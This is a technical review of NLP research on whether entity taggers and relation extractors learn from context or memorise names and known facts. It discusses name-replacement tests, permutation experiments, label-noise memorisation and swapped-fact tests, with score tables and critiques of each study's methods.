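### Changing the name and keeping the sentence

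In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, the same team (Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) also tested reliance on names by replacing every person's name in the CoNLL03 test set with a single name, such as "John Smith", and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. They replaced first names with first names and surnames with surnames, and repeated the test with 20 names per group. Most groups were countries, chosen from the 15 most populous. A separate group of "difficult" American names included Native American and African American names as well as names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown.

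The table shows word-level F1 on persons for some of these groups. All the taggers learned from the original training data.

| Names in the test sentences | GloVe | GloVe + letters | BERT | BERT's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| American, common | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Russian | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Indian | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Ethiopian | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
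| Nigerian | 94.1 | 96.8 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| American, difficult | 90.2 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 88.5 |
| Indonesian | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.8 |
| Vietnamese | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 | 84.2 |

BERT's precision stays at about 98% throughout, so its losses come almost entirely from missed names. It scores highest on Vietnamese names but falls behind both GloVe taggers on Ethiopian ones, so pretraining helps more with some kinds of unfamiliar names than with others.

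National origin cannot explain the whole pattern, because Russian and Indian names were easier than the original ones and some American names were hard. Scores also depend on what a name resembles. The GloVe tagger's two lowest scores were 37.8 for "Trinity Washington" and 37.9 for the Vietnamese name "My On", which looks like two English words. Without "My On", the tagger's average for Vietnamese names would rise from 84.2 to 86.6. With only 20 names in each group, a few unusual names can noticeably change a country's score.

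In a second version, Agarwal and colleagues also replaced locations and organisations, swapping banks for other banks and newspapers for other newspapers so the sentences still made sense. With Vietnamese names, F1 over all types fell from 91.2 to 73.6 for the GloVe tagger and from 94.4 to 88.2 for BERT. With Indian names, it fell to 80.7 for the GloVe tagger and 91.5 for BERT. BERT's smaller drops could be because it uses context better or because more of the names appeared in its pretraining data.

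Some of the errors occurred despite clear context. The GloVe tagger labelled the newspapers Hari Bhoomi and Tien Phong as persons after the words "the Italian newspaper", and it failed to label either replacement name as an organisation after "Bottom team". The researchers doubt that the mismatch between "Italian" and the Indian and Vietnamese names caused the newspaper errors, because the tagger correctly labelled Indian and Vietnamese players introduced as German. They published no such examples for BERT.

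Later tests give more reason to doubt that a name's origin has a simple effect on how well models recognise it. In *FLUKE* (2025), which altered Wikipedia sentences, every model recognised names from some regions better than others, but names from outside the English-speaking world were usually easier to recognise. Almost all the models except BERT also relied heavily on capital letters. Mathews (2025), in *Evaluating Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition through Robustness Testing*, attributes many errors to names that are also common words, such as "Mark" and "Will". This explanation fits the other evidence but adds little to it, because the thesis uses invented sentences and gives conflicting scores for the same test.

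Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, changed names and contexts separately in the OntoNotes test set. They replaced names with others of the same detailed class, such as Beijing with Bari, another big city. To change the context, they had BERT suggest less expected alternatives for some of the other words. These are the F1 scores:

| Tagger | Original | New names | New context words | Both |
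|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF without pretraining | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Changing the names hurt performance far more than changing the context, and Lin and colleagues conclude that taggers tend to memorise names instead of reasoning from context. But the comparison is unequal, because they replaced whole names whereas they changed at most three context words per sentence, and the new words still had to fit. They also kept replacement names for entities other than persons only if the tested models mislabelled them without context. They made person names by randomly combining first names and surnames. Selecting names that the models mislabelled makes the loss larger than it would be for ordinary unseen names. It also means that when a tagger labelled one of the selected names correctly, the sentence had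 probably helped.

Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested how a name's form influences large language models. They collected over 12,000 real but rare personal names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put these names into short texts that could be about either a person or the other thing. For example, the surname Adomite, which is one letter away from the mineral adamite, appears in a text that begins "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site".

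Twelve models, most from 2024 and 2025, found between 59% and 87% of these names, but eleven of them found at least 96% of common American first names. Results varied greatly with what the names resembled. GPT-5 found 87% of the names that resembled places but only 12% of those that resembled minerals. Two newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, found 92% to 93% overall.

The texts are deliberately ambiguous, so a model that misses a name has not necessarily ignored the context. In a survey, people also recognised only 66% of a selection of these names as persons, and 33% of the mineral-like ones. The results mainly show how strongly a name's spelling influences a model when the context does not make the type clear.

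### Names that contradict their context

Most replacement tests cannot show why a tagger succeeded. If it labels "Alex Mikhailov" as a person, it may have relied on "Alex", on "-ov" or on the sentence. The score is the same in each case, so a correct label on an unseen name does not prove that the tagger used the context. An error is more informative, but only when the sentence makes the entity type clear. All these tests also leave the training data unchanged. Replacing the names in that data with random strings tests what a tagger can learn from context.

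Ghaddar and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of context with misleading Wikipedia sentences, in which the name suggests one type and the nearby words suggest another. Fine-tuned BERT did far better on these sentences than frozen BERT with an LSTM. Both scored above 98 on control sentences in which the same names had their expected type, such as Obama the president, so unfamiliarity with Wikipedia text does not explain their errors on the misleading sentences. The taggers also found the boundaries of more than 99% of the names in the misleading sentences, so their errors there come from choosing the wrong type rather than missing the name.

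Pretraining seems to account for much of fine-tuned BERT's advantage. When Ghaddar and colleagues randomised all of BERT's starting weights except those in its embedding layer, its score fell to the level of the LSTM taggers. They attribute the advantage to BERT's pretraining task of predicting hidden words, which forces it to use context.

The selection method kept a sentence only if a simple model that saw just the words near the name labelled the name correctly, so it favours sentences with strong clues close to the name. Fine-tuned BERT still labelled about a quarter of these names wrong. Most names in ordinary text do not contradict their context, so a tagger can rely on the name and still score well on a standard test set.

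## Does repetition of names in the training data harm learning from context?

A tagger can memorise names that recur in its labelled data, which may reduce its need to learn from the rest of the sentence. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), a different team from the makers of *RockNER*, argue in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* that this happens. Their experiments show that a tagger depends heavily on what names look like. They do not establish that repetition weakens learning from context, because the two scores behind that claim come from different sets of mentions.

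### Two ways to scramble the names

The experiments use ACE2005, a corpus with seven entity types, including vehicles, weapons and geopolitical entities such as countries. According to *Annotation Tasks and Specifications* from LDC, the consortium that produced the corpus, annotators tag every mention of an entity, whether it is a name, a common noun or a pronoun. "Putin", "the president" and "he" can therefore all be person mentions. Lin and colleagues needed this property because, in a corpus that labels only names, a tagger could not distinguish a random string that stands for "Putin", which should be tagged, from one that stands for "the president", which should not.

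The corpus has 18,739 training mentions and 2,314 test mentions, of which 58.4% also occur in the training data. The tagger is a fine-tuned BERT with a CRF layer, in a version that ignores capital letters. Lin and colleagues replaced the mentions in both the training and the test data with random strings of words, then trained the tagger again. They did this in two ways:

- Name permutation gives each distinct mention one random string and uses it everywhere. If "Putin" becomes "the united" in training, it is also "the united" in the test data.
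- Mention permutation draws a new string for every occurrence, so "Putin" may be "the united" in one sentence and "which girl" in another.

Name permutation removes the typical form of names but keeps their repetition. Mention permutation removes both, so the tagger can use only the context. The table gives F1 scores.

| Type | Original | Name permutation | Mention permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
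| Person | 86.31 | 73.41 | 61.78 |
| Organisation | 76.49 | 44.34 | 39.40 |
| Geopolitical entity | 80.89 | 49.71 | 33.27 |
| Facility | 69.23 | 37.96 | 32.16 |
| Location | 40.58 | 28.24 | 18.60 |
| Weapon | 74.70 | 33.33 | 9.38 |
| Vehicle | 61.97 | 23.93 | 21.92 |
| All | 81.76 | 62.28 | 51.58 |

Context alone still supports an F1 of more than 60 for persons, but less than 10 for weapons.

### Name regularity

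Lin and colleagues use "name regularity" to mean the internal structure that names of one type share, such as a first name followed by a surname, or "Street" at the end. They expected it to matter most for unseen mentions, so they scored seen and unseen mentions separately. They counted a wrong prediction as seen if the predicted string was a mention in the training data, and as unseen otherwise.

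| Data | Precision: seen, unseen | Recall: seen, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.37, 72.97 | 89.08, 79.11 |
| Name permutation | 82.47, 38.29 | 76.31, 46.72 |

Recall is 10 points lower on unseen mentions than on seen ones with the original names, and almost 30 points lower with random strings. The tagger can still memorise that "the united" is a person, and its precision on seen strings hardly changes, but it finds fewer than half of the unseen ones.

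Name regularity probably explains much of this loss, but using random strings also removes any benefit from the real names' presence in the pretraining data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Ghaddar and colleagues object that random replacement creates sentences unlike anything in the pretraining text, and that it often leaves no clue to the right answer. Lin and colleagues had already addressed the second objection, arguing that real text has the same problem because only someone who has heard of *La La Land* can tell that "La La Land is great, we like it" is about a film. This defence is fair for film titles, but less so for personal names, which usually look like names even when they are new.

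Retraining on the random strings also matters. Ghaddar and colleagues shuffled the mentions in the CoNLL03 test set across types, so that a place name could appear where a person's name belonged, but did not change the training data. Fine-tuned BERT scored only 25.46. The datasets differ, so the comparison with 51.58 is loose, but a tagger trained on ordinary names had learned to rely on them, and after the shuffle they pointed to the wrong types.

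### The argument about coverage

Lin and colleagues call the share of test mentions that also occur in the training data "mention coverage". Name permutation preserves this coverage, while mention permutation reduces it almost to zero. A tagger did better on unseen strings after mention permutation, with a precision of 49.40 and a recall of 54.01, than after name permutation, with 38.29 and 46.72. Lin and colleagues reason that it should have done equally well in both cases if repetition did no harm. They conclude that high coverage leads a tagger to memorise frequent names and neglect informative contexts.

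The mechanism is plausible, and large language models show a parallel. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how far models follow a supplied text that contradicts what they learned in pretraining. During instruction tuning on one dataset, Llama 2's reliance on the text rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples that a model can answer from memory. Early on, examples that require the text have the largest errors and so dominate the updates. Once the model handles those, the updates come mostly from the other examples and strengthen its use of memory. This gives the mechanism some support but doesn't test it in NER, because the task is question answering and the memorised facts come from pretraining rather than repeated labels.

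The NER comparison itself has a serious flaw. Under mention permutation nearly every test mention is unseen, including the 58% that were seen before. This is visible in the scores, since a precision of 49.40 and a recall of 54.01 give an F1 of 51.60, almost exactly the overall 51.58. The unseen group under name permutation is only the other 42%. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

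| | Name permutation, unseen group | Mention permutation, nearly all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions to find | 963 | 2,314 |
| Correct predictions | 450 | 1,250 |
| Wrong predictions | 725 | 1,280 |

The larger group may simply contain easier mentions, most obviously pronouns. *A Light-weight Approach to Coreference Resolution for Named Entities* finds that ten forms, including "he", "it" and "they", make up about 86% of the pronouns in another part of the ACE collection. Almost any pronoun in a test set will therefore have occurred in training. Name permutation turns every "he" into the same string, which keeps it in the seen group. Mention permutation moves it to the unseen group, where a context such as "___ said" may make it easy to recognise.

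Some pronouns are difficult. *Techniques for Jointly Extracting Entities and Relations* (2021) points out that "its" can refer to a company or a country. In *Nested Named Entity Recognition via Second-best Sequence Learning and Decoding* (2019), a tagger missed or mislabelled "they" in "They roar, they screech", where the word refers to tanks. It is unknown how easy the added mentions are on average, but if the 963 mentions were no easier to find under mention permutation, recall on the rest would have to be about 59%, some 12 points higher, to produce the overall 54%. A difference of that size is plausible, given that recall under mention permutation is 66% for persons and 39% for organisations.

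A different mix of entity types cannot fully explain the rise in recall, because recall also rose within each of the four types that Lin and colleagues report. The smallest rise was 3.7 points, for geopolitical entities, and the largest was 11.1, for organisations. But each type contains names, common nouns and pronouns, and their proportions may differ between the two groups.

The precision figures are even harder to compare. When a tagger wrongly marks ordinary text, the marked words usually do not match a training mention, so the error counts against the unseen group. Under name permutation, that group has most of the errors of this kind from the whole test set but fewer than half of the mentions. Suppose the tagger trained under mention permutation had only 963 mentions to find, with the same recall. If it still made all 1,280 wrong predictions, its precision would be 29%. If the wrong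 predictions fell in proportion to the mentions, its precision would stay at 49%. The 38% under name permutation lies between the two, so we cannot tell from precision which tagger is better.

### What a like-for-like test would need

A fair test would give both taggers the same test sentences, filled with the same strings, none of which either tagger had seen before. Only the training data would differ, with repeated strings for one tagger and a new string for every mention for the other. Much of this could be done with existing data, by running the tagger trained under name permutation on the mention-permuted test set. Separate scores for names, common nouns and pronouns would show whether any benefit extends to names. Several random draws of strings would also help, since some strings happen to look more like names than others. Lin and colleagues repeated their experiments with other divisions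 of the corpus and reached the same conclusions, but a new division does not make the two groups comparable.

Hachmeier and Jäschke (2024), in *A Benchmark and Robustness Study of In-Context-Learning with Large Language Models*, used a similar design to study another question. They took 1,067 sentence templates from Reddit posts and YouTube video titles and filled each with song titles and artists from three groups. A language model could answer questions about the first group but not the second. The third group came out after the model's training data ended. Because the sentences stay the same, differences in the scores must come from the names. The same design could compare names that are repeated more or less often in the training data.

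### Fewer sentences or fewer names

Lin and colleagues also asked how much labelled text a tagger needs to learn contexts rather than names. In context reduction, they kept some of the training sentences, copied them, and filled the copies with names of the same type from the full training set, so the tagger saw all the original names in fewer contexts. In mention reduction, they kept every sentence but drew the names from a small part of the original list. A third version dropped sentences, which reduced both names and contexts. They varied the share they kept from 5% to 100%.

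Performance fell steadily as whole sentences were dropped, and also as names were reduced. But when all the names were kept, keeping more than about 30% of the sentences brought no clear improvement for persons, organisations or geopolitical entities. Recognition of facilities, which are much rarer in the corpus, kept improving. Lin and colleagues infer that a pretrained tagger can learn contexts from a moderate amount of labelled text and learn names from other sources, such as lists.

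This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their coverage argument. If a tagger neglects context when names repeat, extra contexts will not raise its score, whether or not it has already learned all it can from context. A more direct test would reduce the number of sentences under mention permutation, where only context can help. The test sentences also come from the same sources as the training sentences, so we can infer little from the 30% figure about how many contexts a tagger needs for a new genre.

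### Films, songs, books and series

To check their findings on real names, Lin and colleagues collected Wikipedia sentences that mention films, television series, songs or books. Such titles can be almost any phrase, like *Gone with the Wind*. They trained on 5,000 sentences, about as many as in ACE2005, and tested on 10,000. Only 27% of the test mentions had been seen in training. This time they used a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals, because case turned out to matter.

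| Type | Precision: seen, unseen | Recall: seen, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 80.68, 71.48 | 88.43, 71.43 |
| Television series | 91.48, 65.77 | 88.03, 74.73 |
| Song | 77.94, 56.42 | 68.83, 62.50 |
| Book | 83.72, 53.99 | 68.57, 55.03 |
| All | 87.44, 66.59 | 86.30, 71.13 |

The gap in recall is 15 points, compared with 10 in the original ACE2005 data, which fits the claim that irregular names are harder to recognise when they are new. The gap is half that for random strings. Lin and colleagues suggest that capital letters and standard phrases such as "in the film" help. In this dataset too, adding sentences beyond about 3,000 improved the scores very little.

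Two features of the data inflate the tagger's scores. Every sentence contains at least one title, which raises precision by leaving fewer chances for false alarms. BERT's pretraining data also probably included many of the "unseen" titles, perhaps in the same Wikipedia articles. A later system description, *Multilinguals at SemEval-2022 Task 11* (2022), also found titles difficult. All three of its BERT-based taggers did worst on creative works, and they often failed on names of five or more words, which were rare in training.

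### When BERT memorises during fine-tuning

The coverage argument assumes that taggers readily memorise their training labels. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, examined when BERT does so. They randomly changed up to half of the labels in the CoNLL03 training set and followed the tagger from epoch to epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Because they knew which labels were wrong, they could measure how well BERT fitted those separately. They describe three phases:

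1. In the fitting phase, BERT learns general patterns, and its scores on the training and validation data rise quickly.
2. In the settling phase, both scores stay level for several epochs. BERT ignores the wrong labels and keeps predicting the right ones, so its accuracy on the corrupted examples is worse than chance.
3. In the memorisation phase, BERT learns the wrong labels one by one, and its validation score falls.

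If training stops in the second, settling phase, corrupting 30% of the labels lowers the validation score by only 0.9%. BERT's error on the corrupted examples stays high, so they can be detected. After four epochs, Tänzer and colleagues split the training examples into a low-error and a high-error group, using the threshold that best separated the two. Treating the high-error group as mislabelled identified the wrong labels with an F1 of 94% when a tenth of the labels were wrong and 98% when half were. RoBERTa and a similar encoder, DeBERTa, went through the same phases. A BERT with random starting weights had no settling phase, so the resistance to noise comes from pretraining.

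Pretraining also makes BERT forget fewer of the examples it learns. Tänzer and colleagues counted an example as forgotten if the tagger labelled it correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. Of the examples each model learned on CoNLL03, pretrained BERT forgot 3% at least once, the BERT with random weights 10% and a BiLSTM 78%. On JNLPBA, a biomedical corpus, the figures were 17%, 26% and 99%. The word that BERT forgot most often in CoNLL03 was a stray "The" labelled as a location, at the end of a cricket report's opening line. That label looks like an annotation error, and BERT repeatedly went back to predicting a more sensible one.

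Real annotation errors are harder for a model to ignore than random ones. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, trained a larger multilingual encoder on part of CoNLL03 with labels from several sources, including the original experts, crowd workers and GPT-3.5. For each source, they also made a version with about as many errors of the same kinds, placed at random. The encoder memorised the real errors from the start of training. The experts' labels, 5.5% of which were wrong, reduced F1 from 94.0 to 89.8, while a similar number of artificial errors reduced it only to 93.7.

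Merdjanovska and colleagues explain that real labelling errors follow patterns that a model can learn. An annotator who labels "Swiss" as a location once will probably do it again. With the experts' labels, the encoder did about as well on unseen names as on names with correct training labels, but poorly on names with wrong ones, so having seen a name was a disadvantage if its label was wrong.

Two studies of arithmetic disagree about whether models learn general patterns first. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on sums with some wrong answers first gave the right answers even to those sums, then memorised the wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models memorised the wrong labels faster than the right ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) finds much greater damage from wrong labels than Tänzer and colleagues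 did. Flipping 40% of the labels in a two-class sentiment task reduced a small Qwen2 model's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%. With only two classes, all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label, whereas random errors in NER are spread over several types.

### Why the same tagger fails on rare classes

BERT tends to follow frequent patterns, which makes it worse at learning classes with few examples. Tänzer and colleagues removed all but a few of the CoNLL03 training sentences that contain a location, and did the same for miscellaneous names. BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all, and its score levelled off at about 100 examples. On JNLPBA, where they reduced the examples of DNA and proteins, BERT needed almost 50 examples before it began to predict the class.

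Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a theory that connects this failure with resistance to noise. Feldman measures how far a learning method memorises example i by comparing training with and without it:

memorisation of i = P(correct label for i | trained with i) − P(correct label for i | trained without i)

A high value means that nothing else in the data would have led the method to that label. If one label in the training data is wrong but many similar examples have the right one, the method can safely ignore the wrong label. But if an example is the only one of its kind, nothing in the data shows whether it is an error or belongs to a rare group that will appear again. A method that ignores isolated labels therefore resists scattered errors but also misses rare groups. Feldman gives an example of 50,000 samples from a distribution with a few common items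 and many rare ones. About 17% of the samples occur once, and failing to fit them raises the error rate by about seven percentage points.

The theory fits BERT only in part. When trained on few location sentences, BERT still fitted those sentences about as well as usual, but its score on new ones collapsed. Feldman assumes that learning one member of a group helps with the others, which is reasonable for photographs of one species of bird, but memorising "Lyon" as a location does little to help BERT recognise "Kyoto". Recognising a rare class is also a different problem from recognising a new name in a common class. BERT has thousands of examples to learn what mentions of people look like, so it can recognise a person it has never seen.

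Tänzer and colleagues' remedy, ProtoBERT, replaces BERT's usual output layer with a comparison between each word and an average example of each class. If S<sub>k</sub> is a sample of training words with label k, and f(x) is the vector that BERT and one further layer compute for word x, the centre of the class is

c<sub>k</sub> = (1 / |S<sub>k</sub>|) Σ f(x<sub>i</sub>), summed over the words x<sub>i</sub> in S<sub>k</sub>

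The probability of a class falls with the distance between f(x) and the class's centre, c<sub>k</sub>. Ordinary words have no centre, so the network learns a cut-off distance, and a word further than this from every centre is probably not part of a name. Each training step uses a new sample, in which rare classes can have a larger share than in the corpus. A few examples are therefore enough to place a class, even when other classes are much more common.

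With 15 location sentences, ProtoBERT scored 40 points higher than BERT on locations. On the complete datasets, the results were mixed:

| Dataset | BERT | ProtoBERT |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | 89.35 | 89.87 |
| JNLPBA | 75.36 | 73.91 |
| WNUT17 | 44.09 | 48.62 |

The improvement on WNUT17, where every test name is unseen, is the most relevant here. Most of it came from recall, which rose from 37.4% to 44.0%, while precision barely changed. Tänzer and colleagues attribute BERT's low score on WNUT17 to the lack of overlap between training and test names. But WNUT17 also has a small training set, divided among six types, so ProtoBERT may have gained more from its handling of scarce classes than from any better use of context.

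## Do relation extractors read the sentence or recall known facts?

Relation extractors built on pretrained encoders both read the sentence and recall known facts. They score far higher on relations that also occur in their training data than on new ones. When a sentence reverses a known fact, many of them output the known fact instead of the stated relation. But they also extract many relations absent from their training data.

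### Scores on known and new relations

Taillé and colleagues tested end-to-end extractors, which have to find the names as well as the relations, on the datasets CoNLL04 (news sentences with five relation types), ACE2005 and SciERC (scientific text). They sorted the test relations by whether the training data contain the whole triple (exact match), only one of its arguments in the same role (partial match) or neither (new).

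All the extractors use BERT, or its scientific version SciBERT for SciERC, but in different ways:

- SpERT fine-tunes one encoder for both tasks. It finds the entities, then classifies each pair from the two entities' vectors and a summary of the words between them.
- Ent-SpERT is SpERT without that summary. It still has some context through BERT's vectors for the entities.
- PURE fine-tunes two encoders. The first finds the entities and their types. PURE then inserts markers for these entities into the sentence, and the second encoder classifies the relation from the markers.
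- TABTO keeps BERT frozen and trains two connected networks on top, one for the sequence of words and one for a table of word pairs.

The table gives F1 under the "boundaries" standard, which ignores entity types.

| Dataset | Relations | Share | Ent-SpERT | SpERT | TABTO | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04 | exact | 23% | 92.3 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 90.1 |
| | partial | 34% | 60.8 | 67.0 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
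| | new | 43% | 54.6 | 59.0 | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| ACE05 | exact | 23% | 77.0 | 84.8 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| | partial | 63% | 52.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 | 60.5 |
| | new | 14% | 38.9 | 42.3 | 44.6 | 47.1 |
| SciERC | partial | 30% | 48.1 | 53.1 | – | 54.0 |
| | new | 69% | 41.9 | 46.0 | – | 44.8 |

SciERC has only five exact matches, too few to score, and TABTO cannot handle its nested entities.

Part of these gaps comes from failing to find the names. On CoNLL04, SpERT's NER score is 95.4 for seen names and 81.2 for unseen names. If these were the chances of finding each name, SpERT would find both names in about 91% of seen pairs and 66% of unseen pairs. Missed names could therefore explain up to 25 points of the 32-point gap between exact matches and new relations. The real figure is probably lower, because a new relation can connect two seen names.

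On CoNLL04, Ent-SpERT, which removes the words between the entities, scores 6.2 points lower than SpERT on partial matches and 4.4 lower on new relations, but no lower on exact matches. This fits the idea that the extractor recognises known pairs from their names. On ACE05, the loss is largest on exact matches (7.8 points) and smallest on new relations (3.4), although Taillé and colleagues describe the CoNLL04 pattern as general.

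### What a lookup table can do

Taillé and colleagues also built a baseline that only repeats triples from the training data. On exact matches in CoNLL04 it scores 90.9, about the same as the four extractors, so the extractors' high scores there cannot show whether they read the sentence. On exact matches in ACE05 the baseline scores only 37.9, while the extractors score between 77 and 86, so on that dataset they must be using the sentence even for triples they have seen.

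Pronouns explain much of this difference. Mentions in CoNLL04 are mostly proper names, so a repeated triple is usually a repeated fact. ACE05 mentions include many common nouns and pronouns, so a triple that connects "he" with "company" can match one in the training data about a different man and firm. Pronouns also recur in the same position in many relations, which helps explain why 63% of ACE05 relations are partial matches. The 42-point gap between SpERT's scores on exact and new relations in ACE05 therefore reflects familiar wording at least as much as familiar facts.

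### Benchmarks with almost no new relations

Two other popular benchmarks contain even more repetition. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does it Really Generalize Well on Unseen Data?*, found that 89.6% of the test triples in NYT and 91.1% of those in WebNLG also occur in training, and fewer than 2% are new. CasRel, one of the extractors they tested, has an overall F1 of 90.1 on NYT. Its F1 is 93.8 on triples that occur in training, 64.6 on those that partly match a training triple, and 45.4 on new ones.

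Lee and colleagues then redivided NYT so that only 14% of the test triples were exact matches and 19% were new. CasRel's F1 fell to 62.9. Weighting its original score on each group of triples by that group's new share gives about 65, so the new mix of triples explains roughly 25 of the 27 points lost. In the NER transfer from CoNLL03 to OntoNotes*, by contrast, the changed mix of names explained little of the loss.

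The gap persists in recent extractors that use BERT. In *A Multi-granularity Interaction Network for Relational Triple Extraction*, Luo, Chen and Zhan (2026) compare their extractor with earlier ones on the redivided NYT, where scores range from 81 to 89 on exact matches and from 42 to 53 on new triples. They put the share of exact matches in the original NYT test set at 77%, apparently because they count each distinct triple once.

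The way NYT was labelled also rewards recalling known facts. Its makers labelled newspaper sentences automatically by matching the names in them to facts in a database called Freebase. A sentence can therefore be labelled with a fact it does not state, and an extractor that recalls the fact gets credit for it. Every training sentence also contains at least one triple. When *90% F1 Score in Relational Triple Extraction* (2023) added test sentences without triples, the extractors produced triples for them anyway, so precision dropped sharply.

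### Reversing a known fact

Taillé and colleagues tested recall more directly by swapping the names in CoNLL04 test sentences. For example, "John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated President Lincoln, was an actor" became "President Lincoln, who assassinated John Wilkes Booth, was an actor". An extractor that reads the sentence should output the new correct triple, (President Lincoln, Kill, John Wilkes Booth), even though the training data contain the reverse.

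They used only sentences with exactly one "Kill" or one "Located in" relation. The table gives F1 under the strict standard, which also requires the right entity types. The last column shows how often the extractor outputs the original triple when given the swapped sentence, so lower is better.

| Relation | Extractor | Original sentence | Swapped sentence | Reverse, unstated relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
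| Kill | Ent-SpERT | 85.1 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| | SpERT | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| | TABTO | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| | PURE | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 |
| Located in | Ent-SpERT | 78.3 | 30.3 | 24.8 |
| | SpERT | 75.0 | 24.9 | 33.5 |
| | TABTO | 85.3 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| | PURE | 81.2 | 59.3 | 5.1 |

Swapping barely affects the NER scores on the "Kill" sentences, so missed names cannot explain the drop in relation extraction scores. SpERT and TABTO output the familiar killing more often than the one stated in the sentence. PURE scores lowest on the original "Kill" sentences but highest on the swapped ones.

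PURE does better than SpERT on "Kill" mostly because it outputs the false, reversed triple much less often, in 12.0% of the swapped sentences against SpERT's 61.3%. It finds the stated killing only slightly more often, in 44.0% against 37.3%, and extracts neither triple in at least 44% of the sentences. On "Located in", PURE also finds the stated relation much more often than SpERT, in 49.7% of sentences against 19.5%.

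Taillé and colleagues attribute PURE's results to its use of entity types. SpERT and TABTO use the same word-based representation to find an entity and to classify its relations, so the name itself can directly influence the choice of relation. PURE's relation classifier can use the types instead. In a "Kill" relation both entities are persons, so their types don't show who killed whom, and the classifier has to get the direction from elsewhere in the sentence. This explanation is plausible but untested, because PURE also differs in using a separate encoder for each task. Running PURE with markers that omit the types would test it.

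### How far the swap test can be trusted

The test covers two relations in one dataset, because few relations are asymmetric and connect entities of the same type. The published recall figures suggest that the test used just 45 sentences for "Kill" and 37 for "Located in". The difference between PURE and the others on "Kill" is too large for a few unusual sentences to explain, but the results may not hold for other relations.

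Some of the swapped sentences also don't clearly express the reversed relation. "Located in" often appears as a city followed by its country, so "Milan, Italy" becomes "Italy, Milan", which a person probably wouldn't take to mean that Italy is in Milan. The "Kill" results are more convincing because a verb such as "assassinated" makes the direction clear even when the claim is strange. Only SpERT outputs the reverse of "Located in" more often than the stated relation, although the paper's text says that TABTO does too.

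The most serious difficulty is that BERT could have learned who killed Lincoln from its pretraining text, as Taillé and colleagues acknowledge. They do not report separate results for swapped triples that occur in the training data and those that do not, which would have helped to distinguish facts learned from the pretraining text from facts learned from the training data. PURE uses BERT too, so pretrained knowledge alone cannot explain why the extractors differ, but it could still cause many of SpERT's and TABTO's errors.

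Large language models can answer from facts learned in pretraining even when the text contradicts them. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradict known facts, such as a country's capital. Models tended to favour the memorised answer more when they were larger or when the entity was more frequently mentioned. However, the effect of frequency disappeared in two of the larger models, and rewording the question changed a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. In *MemoReason* (2026), models did better on factual tasks than on matched fictitious ones, though this does not establish that they copied known answers.

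Models can also get the direction of a relation wrong in unaltered sentences. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2023) swapped only which entity the prompt presented as the subject. For most relation types, the prediction should then change to "no relation", but fewer than 30% of GPT-3.5's predictions did. GPT-4 did better but still made mistakes.

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, come closest to repeating the swap test with newer models. They asked five small open models to choose between relations such as "child" and "father" for pairs like Niels Bohr and his son Aage, then replaced the real names with invented ones. Average scores fell by about three to four points on sentences from the FewRel dataset and by less than one point on a second dataset, TekGen. Efeoglu and Paschke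 do not treat this as direct evidence of memorisation, partly because a new name can change the meaning of a sentence, for example by suggesting a mother instead of a father.

### Names, types and context

To find out which information extractors need, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, gave them only part of each example. Their main dataset was TACRED, which has 41 relations and a "no relation" label that covers about 80% of its examples. The extractor receives the two entities, so it cannot fail by missing a name. These are BERT's F1 scores:

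| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentence with names | 68.3 |
| Sentence with names replaced by their types | 68.6 |
| Sentence with names hidden | 57.0 |
| Names only | 46.6 |
| Types only | 27.7 |

Replacing the names with their types does not lower the score, so Peng and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information in a name is its type. This is true when the model also sees the rest of the sentence. Without the sentence, models score 19 points higher with names than with types, which means that particular names in TACRED are strongly associated with particular relations. How well a model can predict relations from names alone depends on the dataset. In Wiki80, which draws on Wikipedia, BERT reaches an accuracy of 78.1% from names alone and 81.0% from sentences with hidden names. In ChemProt, a biomedical dataset, its F1 is 46.3 from names alone and 77.7 from sentences with hidden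 names. An earlier survey, *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020), found cases where models did better with only the names than with only the surrounding text.

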